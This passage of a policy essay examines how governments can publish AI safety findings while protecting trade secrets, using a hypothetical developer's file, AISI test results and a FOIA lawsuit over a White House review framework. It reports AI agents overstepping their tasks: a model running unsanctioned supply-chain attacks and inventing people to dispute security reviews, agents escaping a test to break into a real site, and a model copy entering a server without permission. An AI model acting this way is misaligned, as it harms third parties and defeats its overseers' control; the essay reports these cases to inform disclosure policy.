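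In a hypothetical case, Congress passes the Sealed Files Act. In 2028 the AI developer Northmoor submits its safety file, which includes a shortcut that cuts the cost of its break-in test by 90%, and designates all of it a trade secret. Criminals then use AI models to attack several hospitals, and in 2030 Congress amends the act to allow publication.

The 2028 file is now in the same position as Monsanto's middle batch. Congress has authorized the agency to publish it, but the government may have to compensate Northmoor. Northmoor's strongest claim would be for the training recipe (item B), which rivals could use immediately. Its claims for the score and the March 3 incident (item D) would be much weaker, even if it persuaded a court that they were once trade secrets, because rivals would gain little from them and lost customers do not count toward a claim. Security is the reason to keep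 the working attack (item A) secret. Takings law gives the agency little reason to withhold it, because it is worth more to a criminal than to a competitor.

Readers may need the shortcut to judge whether the score is reliable, but publishing it could be expensive for the government. Suppose Northmoor would spend $20 million a year on these tests without the shortcut and spends $2 million with it. Northmoor would keep that saving after publication, but its rivals would gain it too. The Supreme Court treated the continued usefulness of Monsanto's data as irrelevant and looked at the lost competitive advantage. One way to value that loss is to estimate what rivals would have paid for a license. If four of them would each have paid $6 million a year, the government might owe $24 million for every year that the secret would otherwise have lasted.

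Northmoor has notice of the new terms for anything it submits after the 2030 amendment, so it is in the same position as Monsanto was with its last batch of data. Congress can therefore withdraw a promise of secrecy for future submissions without owing compensation, provided that the new terms are clear. The government would still owe compensation if it published files submitted under the old promise.

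Under the Open Findings Act, Northmoor would have had that notice from the start. The agency could publish the score in 2028, and probably the shortcut if readers needed it, with little risk of a claim under Monsanto. But Northmoor might sue before submitting anything, as the tobacco companies did. It would argue that it developed the shortcut in 2026, when no law required disclosure, and that Congress cannot make a company give up existing property in exchange for permission to sell its product. xAI made a takings claim in December 2025, when it sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

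Congress could reduce this risk by offering developers something in return, such as a license or limited protection from lawsuits. It could also require the agency to find publication necessary to explain a specific danger, a much higher standard than the "could" in the Massachusetts law. Publishing only the score and the fact that it exceeds Northmoor's own threshold would resemble Minnesota's rule on listed substances, which the tobacco companies never challenged.

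Hattingh worries that AI laws with unlimited redaction rights will encourage developers to expect secrecy, which would make stricter disclosure rules harder to pass later. Monsanto gives this worry only limited support, because permission to redact a public document is not a promise that the government will keep its own copy secret forever. Philip Morris supports it better, since Torruella inferred an expectation of secrecy from years of lenient rules, even though those rules had promised the companies nothing about Massachusetts. The FRONTIER Act's statement that developers may submit incident reports "confidentially" is ambiguous, since a court could read it as a guarantee of secrecy or as an instruction about how to send the report.

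The Tucker Act also covers contracts with the federal government, so a developer might claim damages for breach if an agency published a test result that a binding testing agreement had promised to keep secret, even if the result was never a trade secret. The unpublished American testing agreements may already contain such promises.

### What EU trade secret law leaves untouched

The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, which defines trade secrets in the usual way, lets companies sue people who unlawfully obtain, use or disclose their secrets.

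The directive does not affect EU or national rules that require a company to disclose trade secrets to the public or to authorities in the public interest. It also does not affect rules that require or allow public authorities to disclose what companies have submitted to them. Under Article 3(2), a disclosure is lawful if EU or national law requires or allows it. Northmoor therefore could not use the directive against the EU's AI Office for a publication that another EU law permitted. But the directive does not itself give the AI Office the power to publish, so the office would need that power from another law.

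The outcome of a compensation claim would be harder to predict in the EU than in the United States. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and requires fair compensation for taking it. However, Margoni and King (2026) observe in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that courts and scholars have linked trade secrets to property, privacy and the freedom to conduct a business, without settling on any of these as the basis for protecting them.

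Disputes have centered on requests for documents. In January 2020 the EU's Court of Justice decided two appeals against the European Medicines Agency. The companies wanted to stop the release of reports they considered confidential: PTC Therapeutics a clinical study report on a human medicine, and MSD Animal Health toxicology reports on a veterinary one. The agency had blacked out some passages and decided to release the rest. Another pharmaceutical company had requested PTC's report, according to Jacobacci's *CJEU, C-175/18 P*.

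Both companies argued that the agency should have presumed the entire reports confidential. The court's adviser, the Advocate General, had supported such a presumption, according to Plesner's *EU Domstolen afviser generel formodning for fortrolighed for kliniske og toksikologiske forsoeg* (2020), but the judges rejected the companies' argument. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), describes a general presumption as "merely an option" for an agency, which may always examine the documents individually instead.

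The companies lost because they could not force the agency to presume secrecy. The court left agencies free to do so where the case law allows it, and a more cautious agency might have done so. *We Can Only Presume*, a 2021 case note, describes the relationship between these presumptions and commercial interests as "shrouded in mist".

The rulings more firmly require the company to show concretely how releasing particular passages would harm it. A general warning that someone might misuse the data is not enough. The company must also explain the harm before the agency decides, because a court judges the decision on the information the agency had at the time. PTC had not specified the passages in time, and later witness statements could not make up for that. Northmoor would probably lose for the same reason if its only objection was the word "confidential" on every page.

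### Letting an authority decide case by case

Margoni and King want an independent authority to check claims of secrecy under the AI Act, a system they call "authority-mediated trade secrecy". They focus mainly on the summary of training content that developers of general-purpose models must publish. They think the European Commission's template for this summary leaves too many choices to developers.

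Their model comes partly from CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a dispute over an automated credit assessment. The company refused to explain the assessment fully, citing trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that a company in this position must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law may not give trade secrets automatic priority. Margoni and King also cite Antea Polska (2022), in which the court held that public bodies may not simply accept a bidder's claim that parts of its tender are secret. Even if the claim is sound, the public body should disclose the essential content in a neutral form as far as possible.

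Under their proposal, the developer would have to show that publication would reveal a trade secret and that secrecy was necessary. The AI Office or a national authority would then issue a reasoned decision, which a court could review. If the developer won, it would still have to publish something intelligible, such as the categories and sources of its data. The most sensitive material would go only to the authority, perhaps in a secure environment where officials could inspect it without taking a copy. A public register of anonymized decisions would discourage exaggerated claims and help authorities decide similar cases consistently.

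Margoni and King's presumption in favor of transparency has a weaker legal basis for incident reports and test results than for training summaries. The person in the credit case had a legal right to information about her own data, and copyright holders need the training summary to enforce their rights. A hospital that wants to see Northmoor's score has a strong interest in it, but no equally clear right under the AI Act. Legislators could fill that gap by directing the authority to weigh public safety.

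Margoni and King warn that administrative capacity could become a bottleneck, but the workload need not be large, because few companies train frontier models. If 12 developers each made 40 contested claims a year and each claim took an official three days, reviewing them would take 1,440 working days, the equivalent of about seven full-time staff. Placing the burden of proof on developers would reduce the workload, because an official can reject an unexplained claim in minutes.

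Finding people who can judge the claims is harder. To decide whether Northmoor's testing shortcut is a secret, an official has to know what other laboratories already do, and most people with that knowledge work for Northmoor or its competitors. A rival's engineer could tell whether the method was already known, but the authority cannot ask one without revealing the method to a competitor. Courts sometimes use a "confidentiality club", a few named people who may see the material under strict conditions. An AI authority could recruit academics for the same purpose if they agreed not to work for a competitor for a year or two.

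Case-by-case review is also slow and hard to predict. When Northmoor submits a file, it cannot know which parts will stay secret, so it may write less. A fixed rule that test scores are public and training recipes are secret would settle most claims in advance, and the authority would only have to decide hard cases like the shortcut. The authority would also need a rule for late decisions. If a disputed passage stays secret until the authority decides, Northmoor has an incentive to delay the decision by sending a 200-page objection six weeks before launch.

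## Publishing safety findings from confidential submissions

An agency can tell hospitals that a model from Northmoor, an invented developer, breaks into networks. It can describe the danger in its own words without releasing Northmoor's file or settling any argument over the company's testing shortcut. Governments have five main ways to publish a safety finding while keeping most of the submission secret, and they can combine them.

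| Method | What readers learn | What stays secret | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary with a confidential annex | Conclusions and the main evidence | Attack methods, training details, raw logs | Whoever writes the summary |
| Aggregated, anonymized report | How many incidents happened, perhaps by type | Names, dates, causes | The agency, within limits in the statute |
| Publication with consent | What the developer accepts | What the developer refuses | The developer |
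| Delayed release | Up to the full text, eventually | Everything until a set date or event | Whoever sets the date or decides that the event has happened |
| Public-interest override | What people need to protect themselves | The rest | A named official, sometimes subject to a court |

### Who writes the summary

Under the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, developers publish any public summary of their safety reports themselves. Signatories send the AI Office a full report on each new model, covering its risks, test results and safeguards. They publish a summarized version only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The summary should describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. A signatory may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards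 or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it can skip the summary for a model that qualifies as at least as safe as one already assessed. The chapter does not call for signatories to publish any version of their serious incident reports.

Northmoor could meet these terms with a sentence saying that its model "showed increased cyber capability, which the company has mitigated". A hospital would have only that sentence, while the AI Office would also have the 31 percent score from the simulated break-ins (item C).

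Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) criticize Meta in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* for disclosing only one vague statement about its chemical, biological and nuclear tests of Llama 3.1. Meta said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" for malicious users, but readers could not tell whether it had tested the model with its safeguards on or off. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies at least publish whether a model crossed a stated performance threshold, and give the detailed methods and results to government when security rules out full publication. They also want results both with and without safeguards, because a dangerous model that reliably refuses dangerous requests needs different handling from one that doesn't.

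Under that proposal, Northmoor would have to disclose that its model exceeded the company's own 20 percent limit. The agency could enforce this by writing the summary itself and moving the attack and the training recipe into an annex.

### Annual incident counts

California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in an online list of reports that state agencies must file, shows yearly due dates through 2038 and has a column for a link to each report. SB 53 does not expressly require the Office of Emergency Services to publish its report to lawmakers, but it would be hard to justify withholding a report that contains no names or secrets.

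The report will cover incidents the office has reviewed since the previous report. The office must review what developers send but can choose whether to review reports from the public, so a low incident count might partly reflect a small staff. The count could also omit incidents that a developer reported only to a federal agency, if the office lets developers comply with SB 53 that way.

Section 4(l) of the FRONTIER Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives text as introduced, would require a similar federal report by January 1, 2028. Like California's report, it would have to omit trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it would also have to omit information that would compromise "risk-prevention mechanisms". If three developers' monitoring systems had failed in the same way, California's office could probably report the pattern, but a cautious Under Secretary might cut it. Neither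 text requires a breakdown by type, severity or cause, so a report giving only a single total might be lawful.

### Anonymity among five companies

Suppose the federal report states that one developer lost control of a model during internal use last year. The bill would also require the Under Secretary to publish a list of large developers. If that list has five names and smaller developers had no incidents, a reader who knows nothing else would give each listed company a one in five chance of being the developer in the report. An engineer at another listed company who knows that her own company had no such incident would give each of the remaining companies a one in four chance.

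Companies that had no incident will want to say so publicly. If three of the five tell reporters that it wasn't them, two candidates remain. Once a fourth says the same, anyone can infer that it was Northmoor, even though nobody has leaked anything.

Readers can also identify a developer by comparing reports. Suppose California's report covers five developers and counts three incidents, while the federal report for the same year covers those five and a sixth, and counts four incidents. If both governments count incidents in the same way, the sixth developer had the extra one. Even a single count can reveal something about every developer without naming any, as it would if a report said that all five had caught a model deceiving them.

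Statistical agencies usually handle this problem by suppressing small numbers. The agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, does not publish counts of 1 to 10 patients. The rule works for Medicare because it has tens of millions of patients. In a year with one loss of control, two thefts of model weights and four cases of deception, the same rule would remove every count from a report on AI safety, including the total of seven.

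Combining the categories, or several years, would hide Northmoor better, but a hospital could do little with knowing only that seven incidents of some kind had happened since 2027. These reports can show whether incidents are becoming more common. Legislators should not promise developers that the reports will keep them anonymous, because a company that relies on that promise and is then identified will probably submit a shorter report next time.

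### Named results from the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) at first kept models anonymous, publishing test results for leading models in May 2024 without naming them. That November, it and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation that named Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI's index of posts lists many results for named models since then, including some for a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that AISI tested before Anthropic released it.

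*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that the Anthropic model completed 73 percent of expert-level exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI also tested the model on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

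AISI also reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. It added that the simulated networks had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The post ends with advice on security updates, access controls and logging that organizations could follow without seeing any of Anthropic's documents.

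The September results were more awkward for the developer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model before its public release, with the filters that block cyberattacks turned off. AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. In 29.2 percent of runs, it also carried out a supply-chain attack on simulated projects outside the task, planting malicious code in software that other people install. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent of runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). Astra invented people to submit its code and sometimes had them argue against accurate security reviews.

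AISI then tried clearer instructions on the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behavior. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This result is useful to anyone planning to deploy the model because it shows that careful instructions greatly reduce full attacks but don't eliminate them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds two of AISI's caveats: the model may have noticed it was in a simulation, and OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks.

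On December 1 the institute published results from a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke in on every completed run, again with their cyber safeguards disabled. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued advice alongside the results. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, urged organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and cautioned that the tests do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

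A government can test a model under a confidentiality agreement and still publish the model's name, its score and the test conditions. Criminals would learn little from reading that GPT-6 Astra invented contributors to a software project, since human attackers already do this. They would also learn little from the incidents listed in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket. The post reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 simulated tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes some briefly, such as using a credential to read Slack messages. Readers learn how often and in what way the model misbehaved, but not how to make it misbehave.

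### Can a developer block publication?

The British and American testing agreements are unpublished, so outsiders don't know whether OpenAI could have stopped the September post. The post's content suggests that OpenAI either had no veto or chose not to use one, perhaps to look cooperative.

AISI has also published findings that embarrassed it. Its *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organizations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on August 4 that the institute had documented 19 actions and named the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published its own account, which attributes two unsanctioned actions to its model and notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet.

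But the published posts are a biased sample, because the public would not see a finding that a developer blocked. Some of the named results also did not need anyone's agreement. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI, the American testing center, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. A government that downloads a model owes its developer no confidentiality and does not have to worry about losing access to the developer's next model.

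A public register of tests would make the sample easier to judge. Each entry would name the developer and the date testing began, and would later link to the result or give a reason for withholding it. If disclosing a test of an unreleased model would be sensitive, the entry could appear when the model launches. The register would also show how many of CAISI's assessments have never led to a public finding.

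Section 6(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act gives manufacturers a right to comment, but not a veto, before the Consumer Product Safety Commission publishes information that identifies them. The commission must take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and fair, and it normally gives the company 15 days to comment. If the company objects and the commission still wants to publish, it normally gives five more days' notice, during which the company can sue. The commission can shorten these periods if it finds that public health and safety requires it.

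On April 17, 2021, the commission warned parents about a Peloton treadmill after 39 incidents and the death of a child. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, but recalled the treadmill on May 5. The company's objections did not stop the warning, but consumer groups have long complained that section 6(b) delays warnings and leads officials to weaken them.

An AI agency could work within similar limits. If it sent Northmoor a draft finding ten days after receiving the file, it could publish on day 30, which is 12 days before the launch. A developer could correct errors in the draft and propose other wording for any passage that revealed a trade secret. The developer could agree to this timetable in the testing agreement, since Northmoor would find it harder to refuse before anyone knew the results.

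### Delayed release and the FDA's rejection letters

When publication depends on a company's consent after the fact, the public tends to get a partial account. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends a company a "complete response letter" when it declines to approve a drug in its present form. The letter sets out the agency's objections to a confidential application, so it resembles what a government AI agency would write about a safety submission. For years the FDA generally kept these letters secret unless it later approved the drug, and left companies to describe them.

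In a 2015 study in the medical journal BMJ, FDA staff compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases. The letters contained 687 statements about problems with the applications, and the press releases matched 93 of them, or 14 percent. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug. Only one company mentioned this publicly.

The FDA changed its practice in 2025. On July 10 it published more than 200 letters about applications from 2020 to 2024, all for products it had since approved. Many were already on its website. On September 4 it released 89 more, about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and said it would publish future letters promptly after sending them. It blacked out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Lawyers have questioned whether the FDA's own regulations, which restrict what it may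 disclose about unapproved drugs, allow the September release. An AI statute should therefore expressly authorize the agency to make such disclosures.

The July letters came out after the drugs were approved, which made the letters less sensitive, but the September letters came out while companies were still seeking approval. Publishing before approval is harder on the companies but more useful to patients, who may be deciding whether to join a trial of the drug.

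A delay also needs an end date. Section 4(d)(3) of the FRONTIER Act lets developers postpone reports when they deploy a model confidentially for security reasons, but it doesn't limit how long. If a developer never deploys the model openly, the report never comes out. A one-year limit, which the Under Secretary could extend for stated reasons, would at least require someone to reconsider the delay.

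### The Federal Reserve after Silicon Valley Bank

Bank supervision is more secretive than drug regulation. The Federal Reserve treats its examiners' findings as its own property, so even the bank they examined may not publish them. Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, the day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. On April 28, the Fed published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, along with letters to the bank and other material it does not normally release.

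According to the documents, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In November 2021 examiners had criticized its planning for sudden withdrawals. Barr concluded that supervisors had failed to appreciate how serious the problems were and had not acted forcefully enough on those they found.

Outsiders could now judge both the bank and its regulator, but it was far too late for anyone to move their money. The Fed had reason to stay silent earlier, since announcing that a bank is badly prepared for mass withdrawals could cause them. The same reasoning applies to item A, the working attack on Northmoor's safeguards, because publishing it could cause the harm. It does not apply to the 31 percent score, because telling hospitals about the score would not make the model any better at breaking into their networks.

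The Fed could release its findings because it controlled whether they stayed secret. If a statute gave Northmoor control of the agency's file, the agency might need the company's permission to explain its own mistakes. An AI law should at least require a public review by a set deadline after a catastrophe, and the review should cover what the agency knew beforehand.

### Sorting Northmoor's file

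The agency received the file six weeks before the launch. Suppose it has clear legal power to publish safety findings, gives Northmoor the 15-day and 5-day notices, and has repeated the break-in test on the same 200 simulated networks, with ten attempts at each.

| Item | Publish | Keep secret | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: attack on the safeguards | That a way around them exists, and whether Northmoor has fixed it | The sequence of messages | Existence on day 30; sequence 90 days after a fix, unless it works on another model |
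| B: training recipe | That training used more than 10^26 operations | The data, their order and the tuning methods | Day 30; no release of the recipe |
| C: test result | Both scores, the company's limit and the test conditions | The testing shortcut and the attacks used | Day 30 |
| D: March 3 incident | Date, what happened, how long it lasted, the harm and the remedy | Logs, the design of the monitoring, the supplier's name | Day 30, or when the agency has checked the cause |

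The notice could fit in one paragraph:

> Northmoor plans to release a new model in 12 days. With its safeguards switched off, the model broke into 31 percent of simulated networks in the company's tests and 29 percent in ours, with up to ten attempts at each. The company measured 18 percent when it counted only first attempts. Its limit is 20 percent. We know of a way around the safeguards that Northmoor has not yet fixed. On March 3 a copy of the model entered a company server without permission and ran for nine hours before staff stopped it. They found no damage outside the company. Hospitals should install pending security updates before the release.

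The two-point gap between the scores could easily be chance, because with 200 networks a score near 30 percent typically moves by about three percentage points when the test is repeated. The gap between 31 and 20 is too large to be chance, but the first-attempt figure belongs in the notice because it falls just below the limit.

Under current law, the agency could most easily publish its own score. In the United States, the March 3 incident would be the hardest item to publish because of the Trade Secrets Act and California's need-to-know rule. The agency would be safest publishing it with Northmoor's consent.

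Reasonable people would disagree about the date. Northmoor may not have announced the model, and a launch date is commercially valuable. The company could also argue that the model endangers nobody until people can use it. Hospitals would reply that they can't update all their systems in a day, and that even 12 days is a short time. AISI's September results came out 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, too late to help anyone prepare for the release. The agency could partly address Northmoor's objection by leaving out the launch date and advising hospitals to update now, but rivals would still learn that a new model was coming.

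The sentence about the unfixed weakness is harder to defend, because attackers would learn from it that a search would succeed. But people start trying to defeat a new model's safeguards within hours of its release anyway, and a notice that gave a score "with safeguards switched off" while hiding a known way around them would mislead every hospital that read it. This is Bowen and colleagues' reason for reporting a model's capability and the strength of its safeguards together. If Northmoor fixed the weakness before day 30, the agency could say so and most of the disagreement would disappear, which also gives the company a reason to hurry.

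A rough compute figure for item B would reveal almost nothing new, even though Northmoor might object that it helps rivals estimate its costs. The company is a frontier developer under SB 53 because it crossed 10^26 operations. The agency can leave out the exact figure, 4 × 10^26, which is more useful to a rival than to a hospital.

People who agree about everything else may disagree about whether to publish the notice of the March 3 incident. The incident harmed nobody outside the company, and the aviation reporting system would keep secret the name of a pilot who reported a comparable near miss. Someone who cares most about frank reporting would include the incident only in the annual count and accept that the industry will probably guess whose it was. Someone who cares more about the hospitals would point out that the notice contains only the basic facts, which the law already requires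 Northmoor to report, and that the ten pages on why nobody noticed for nine hours stay confidential. The second view seems stronger for a model that is about to go on sale, but the annual count might be enough for a model that Northmoor never intended to release.

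## The unpublished White House framework for reviewing models

The agency's notice about Northmoor gave both the model's score and Northmoor's own limit, so a hospital reading it could compare the two. If the government had judged the model by a secret limit, the hospital could have read the score and still not known whether officials thought the model was dangerous.

Most of the secrecy rules described so far protect what a developer submits. A government can also keep secret the rules it uses to judge submissions, but the usual reasons for secrecy apply less to those rules. Publishing them reveals no company's trade secrets, and an attacker learns little from knowing that a review lasts 30 days. American bank regulators keep a bank's examination report confidential but publish the manuals that describe what examiners look for, so a bank can prepare and an outsider can ask whether the examiners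 followed the manual.

FOIA makes a similar distinction. An agency can wait for someone to request a company's file, but it must publish its general rules and policies even if no one asks. If it fails to publish a rule that belongs in the Federal Register, it generally cannot use that rule against anyone who had no actual notice of it. But FOIA's exemptions also cover rules, and some rules contain secrets. For example, if Northmoor knew which simulated networks the government would use, it could train its model to look harmless on them.

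### What the June executive order says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to create a test and a framework.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures models' advanced cyber capabilities and sets the threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. Agencies may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

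The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The government's access to a model must be subject to appropriate terms on confidentiality, nondisclosure, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that companies taking part may face probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results, and that collecting such details in federal systems could attract attackers. The order leaves the terms to the framework and does not specify who must sign a nondisclosure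 agreement, how long the duty of confidentiality lasts, or whether it covers the government's own findings. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer whose model leaked would have to rely on its agreement with the government or on other law.

The order therefore classifies the benchmark and protects the developer's model, but it has no secrecy rule for the framework itself. The nonprofit Protect Democracy based a lawsuit on that gap. Its *Complaint* (2026) goes further than the order in places. It says the government gets "exclusive" access for 30 days, but the order does not use the word "exclusive". It also says the government decides which models companies may release, whereas section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

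Still, developers had reason to doubt that the arrangement was purely voluntary. According to the complaint, on June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within 90 minutes. Mythos 5 came back at first only for "trusted partners" designated by agencies. The bureau lifted all controls on June 30. In late June OpenAI also agreed to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. A company that saw this might join a voluntary review because refusing looked riskier.

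### The framework in August

On August 3, an unnamed White House official told Axios that the agencies had finished the framework on time. The official would not describe its contents and said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in support of the lawsuit, collects details of the framework from Axios's reports, which relied on people briefed on White House meetings. The framework reportedly excludes open models and covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, without clearly defining either standard. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logged all access, and the developer would have to restrict its own employees' use of the model. Officials from several parts of the administration would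 conduct the review.

If the report about employees is accurate, the rule could prevent Northmoor's engineers from developing a fix for item A, the working attack on the company's safeguards, during the month when government testers are studying it. The framework may well deal with this, but an outside engineer cannot check, or suggest a better rule, without reading it.

The White House invited selected companies to review the framework on August 4, so some of the largest developers have probably seen the rules while their smaller competitors have not. By contrast, secrecy for a developer's submission normally keeps rivals from seeing information the developer already has.

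### The lawsuit

On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the Treasury, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy in the White House. In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), the group first requested the complete text of the framework. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on, and it asked the same about Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

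The group requested expedited processing, which FOIA allows when an organization that mainly disseminates information shows an urgent need to inform the public. Agencies must decide on such a request within ten days. ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed with the court. The group appealed the next day. The Treasury and the bureau did not reply in time, and the science office asked the group to send its request another way.

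On September 1 the group sued all four in the federal district court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction requiring them to produce the records by September 30. In its memorandum, the group concedes that such injunctions are uncommon in FOIA cases but argues that judges grant them when records would lose their value after a certain date. It cites a 2005 case in which the court ordered the government to release civil rights data before parts of the Voting Rights Act expired. New models were going through the review every few weeks, so a ruling the following year would come too late to affect how the government handled them.

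The complaint also contrasts the government's silence with OpenAI's response to the July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into the site's servers. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two independent organizations had published an analysis based on roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and OpenAI had a reputation to repair. Still, OpenAI explained a serious failure in public without publishing everything it knew, which makes it harder to see why the whole seven-page framework must stay secret.

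In a joint status report on September 15, the group narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, records given to AI companies about the terms of joining Gold Eagle, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programs.

### Thirty records withheld

ONCD answered for all four defendants on October 30. It had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and it released none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had struck in September. (An agreement to process a narrower request does not usually promise that the requester will get anything.)

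ONCD's letter came with a Vaughn index, a list describing each record an agency has withheld and the exemption it claims. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a report published on a small news site, summarizes the entries.

| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1 (classified information), 3 (another secrecy statute), 5 (privileged government documents) |
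| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners cleared for early access | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

The index lists no document described as terms for joining Gold Eagle. Written terms may not exist, or the search may have missed them. The group can ask the court to decide whether the search was adequate.

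Officials were clearing trusted partners by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so any criteria they used in those weeks must have come from another source.

### Are the partners' names a company secret?

According to the index, the trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to ONCD for national security purposes. This is the government's best argument for withholding something a developer supplied.

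Suppose Northmoor sends ONCD a list of 40 customers it wants to give early access, and officials approve 12. The approval is a government decision, but publishing the 12 names would reveal part of Northmoor's list. A rival could approach those customers with a competing offer. If Northmoor normally keeps its customers' names private, Exemption 4 probably protects the names.

The argument doesn't cover a partner whose name didn't come from a developer. The executive order has developers and the government select partners together, so officials may have added a hospital network or a power company that was not on any customer list. The argument also fails for a partner that has already announced its access. Nor does it justify withholding the number of partners, the dates of the approvals or the reasons for them. The 28 messages average less than two pages each, and an official could black out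 the names and release the rest, unless another exemption covered it. ONCD says that it could not reasonably separate any releasable information in the 60 pages. It would be surprising if that were true of every message, though it may be true of a two-line email consisting of names.

The names would show better than anything else in the file whether officials favored anyone, but they are also the part with the strongest case for withholding as commercial information. Exemption 4 has no public-interest override, so the court cannot weigh the public's interest in seeing the names against the commercial interest in keeping them confidential.

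### The cybersecurity act as a secrecy statute

For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act has lapsed before, but it appears to have been in force in October, because the previous extension ran through September 30 and the current one runs to December 11. Even a lapse in October would not have ended the protection, because the act continues to protect information that the government obtained under it before a lapse, and all 30 records date from before September 30.

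The act's narrow coverage is a bigger problem for the government. The act exempts only technical clues about attacks and "defensive measures", such as a way of blocking a hacker's server, that someone shares with the federal government under the act. The name of a bank that gets early access to a model seems to be neither. The framework doesn't obviously qualify either, because the exemption protects information given to the government, and the government wrote the framework itself and then showed it to companies.

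The government could reply that some passages describe weaknesses or protective techniques that developers had reported. The exemption might then cover those passages, but the rest of the document would still not be a defensive measure. A broader reading would let an agency withhold almost any cybersecurity policy under a statute about sharing technical data.

The group had asked for quick release partly so that Congress could see how Gold Eagle worked before deciding whether to renew the 2015 act, which the clearinghouse depends on to share information. The government then cited the same act as a reason to release nothing.

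### Classification and privilege

Exemption 1 protects information only if the government has properly classified it under an executive order. The official who spoke to Axios in August implied that the framework was unclassified. By October ONCD was claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", language close to the standard for top secret information.

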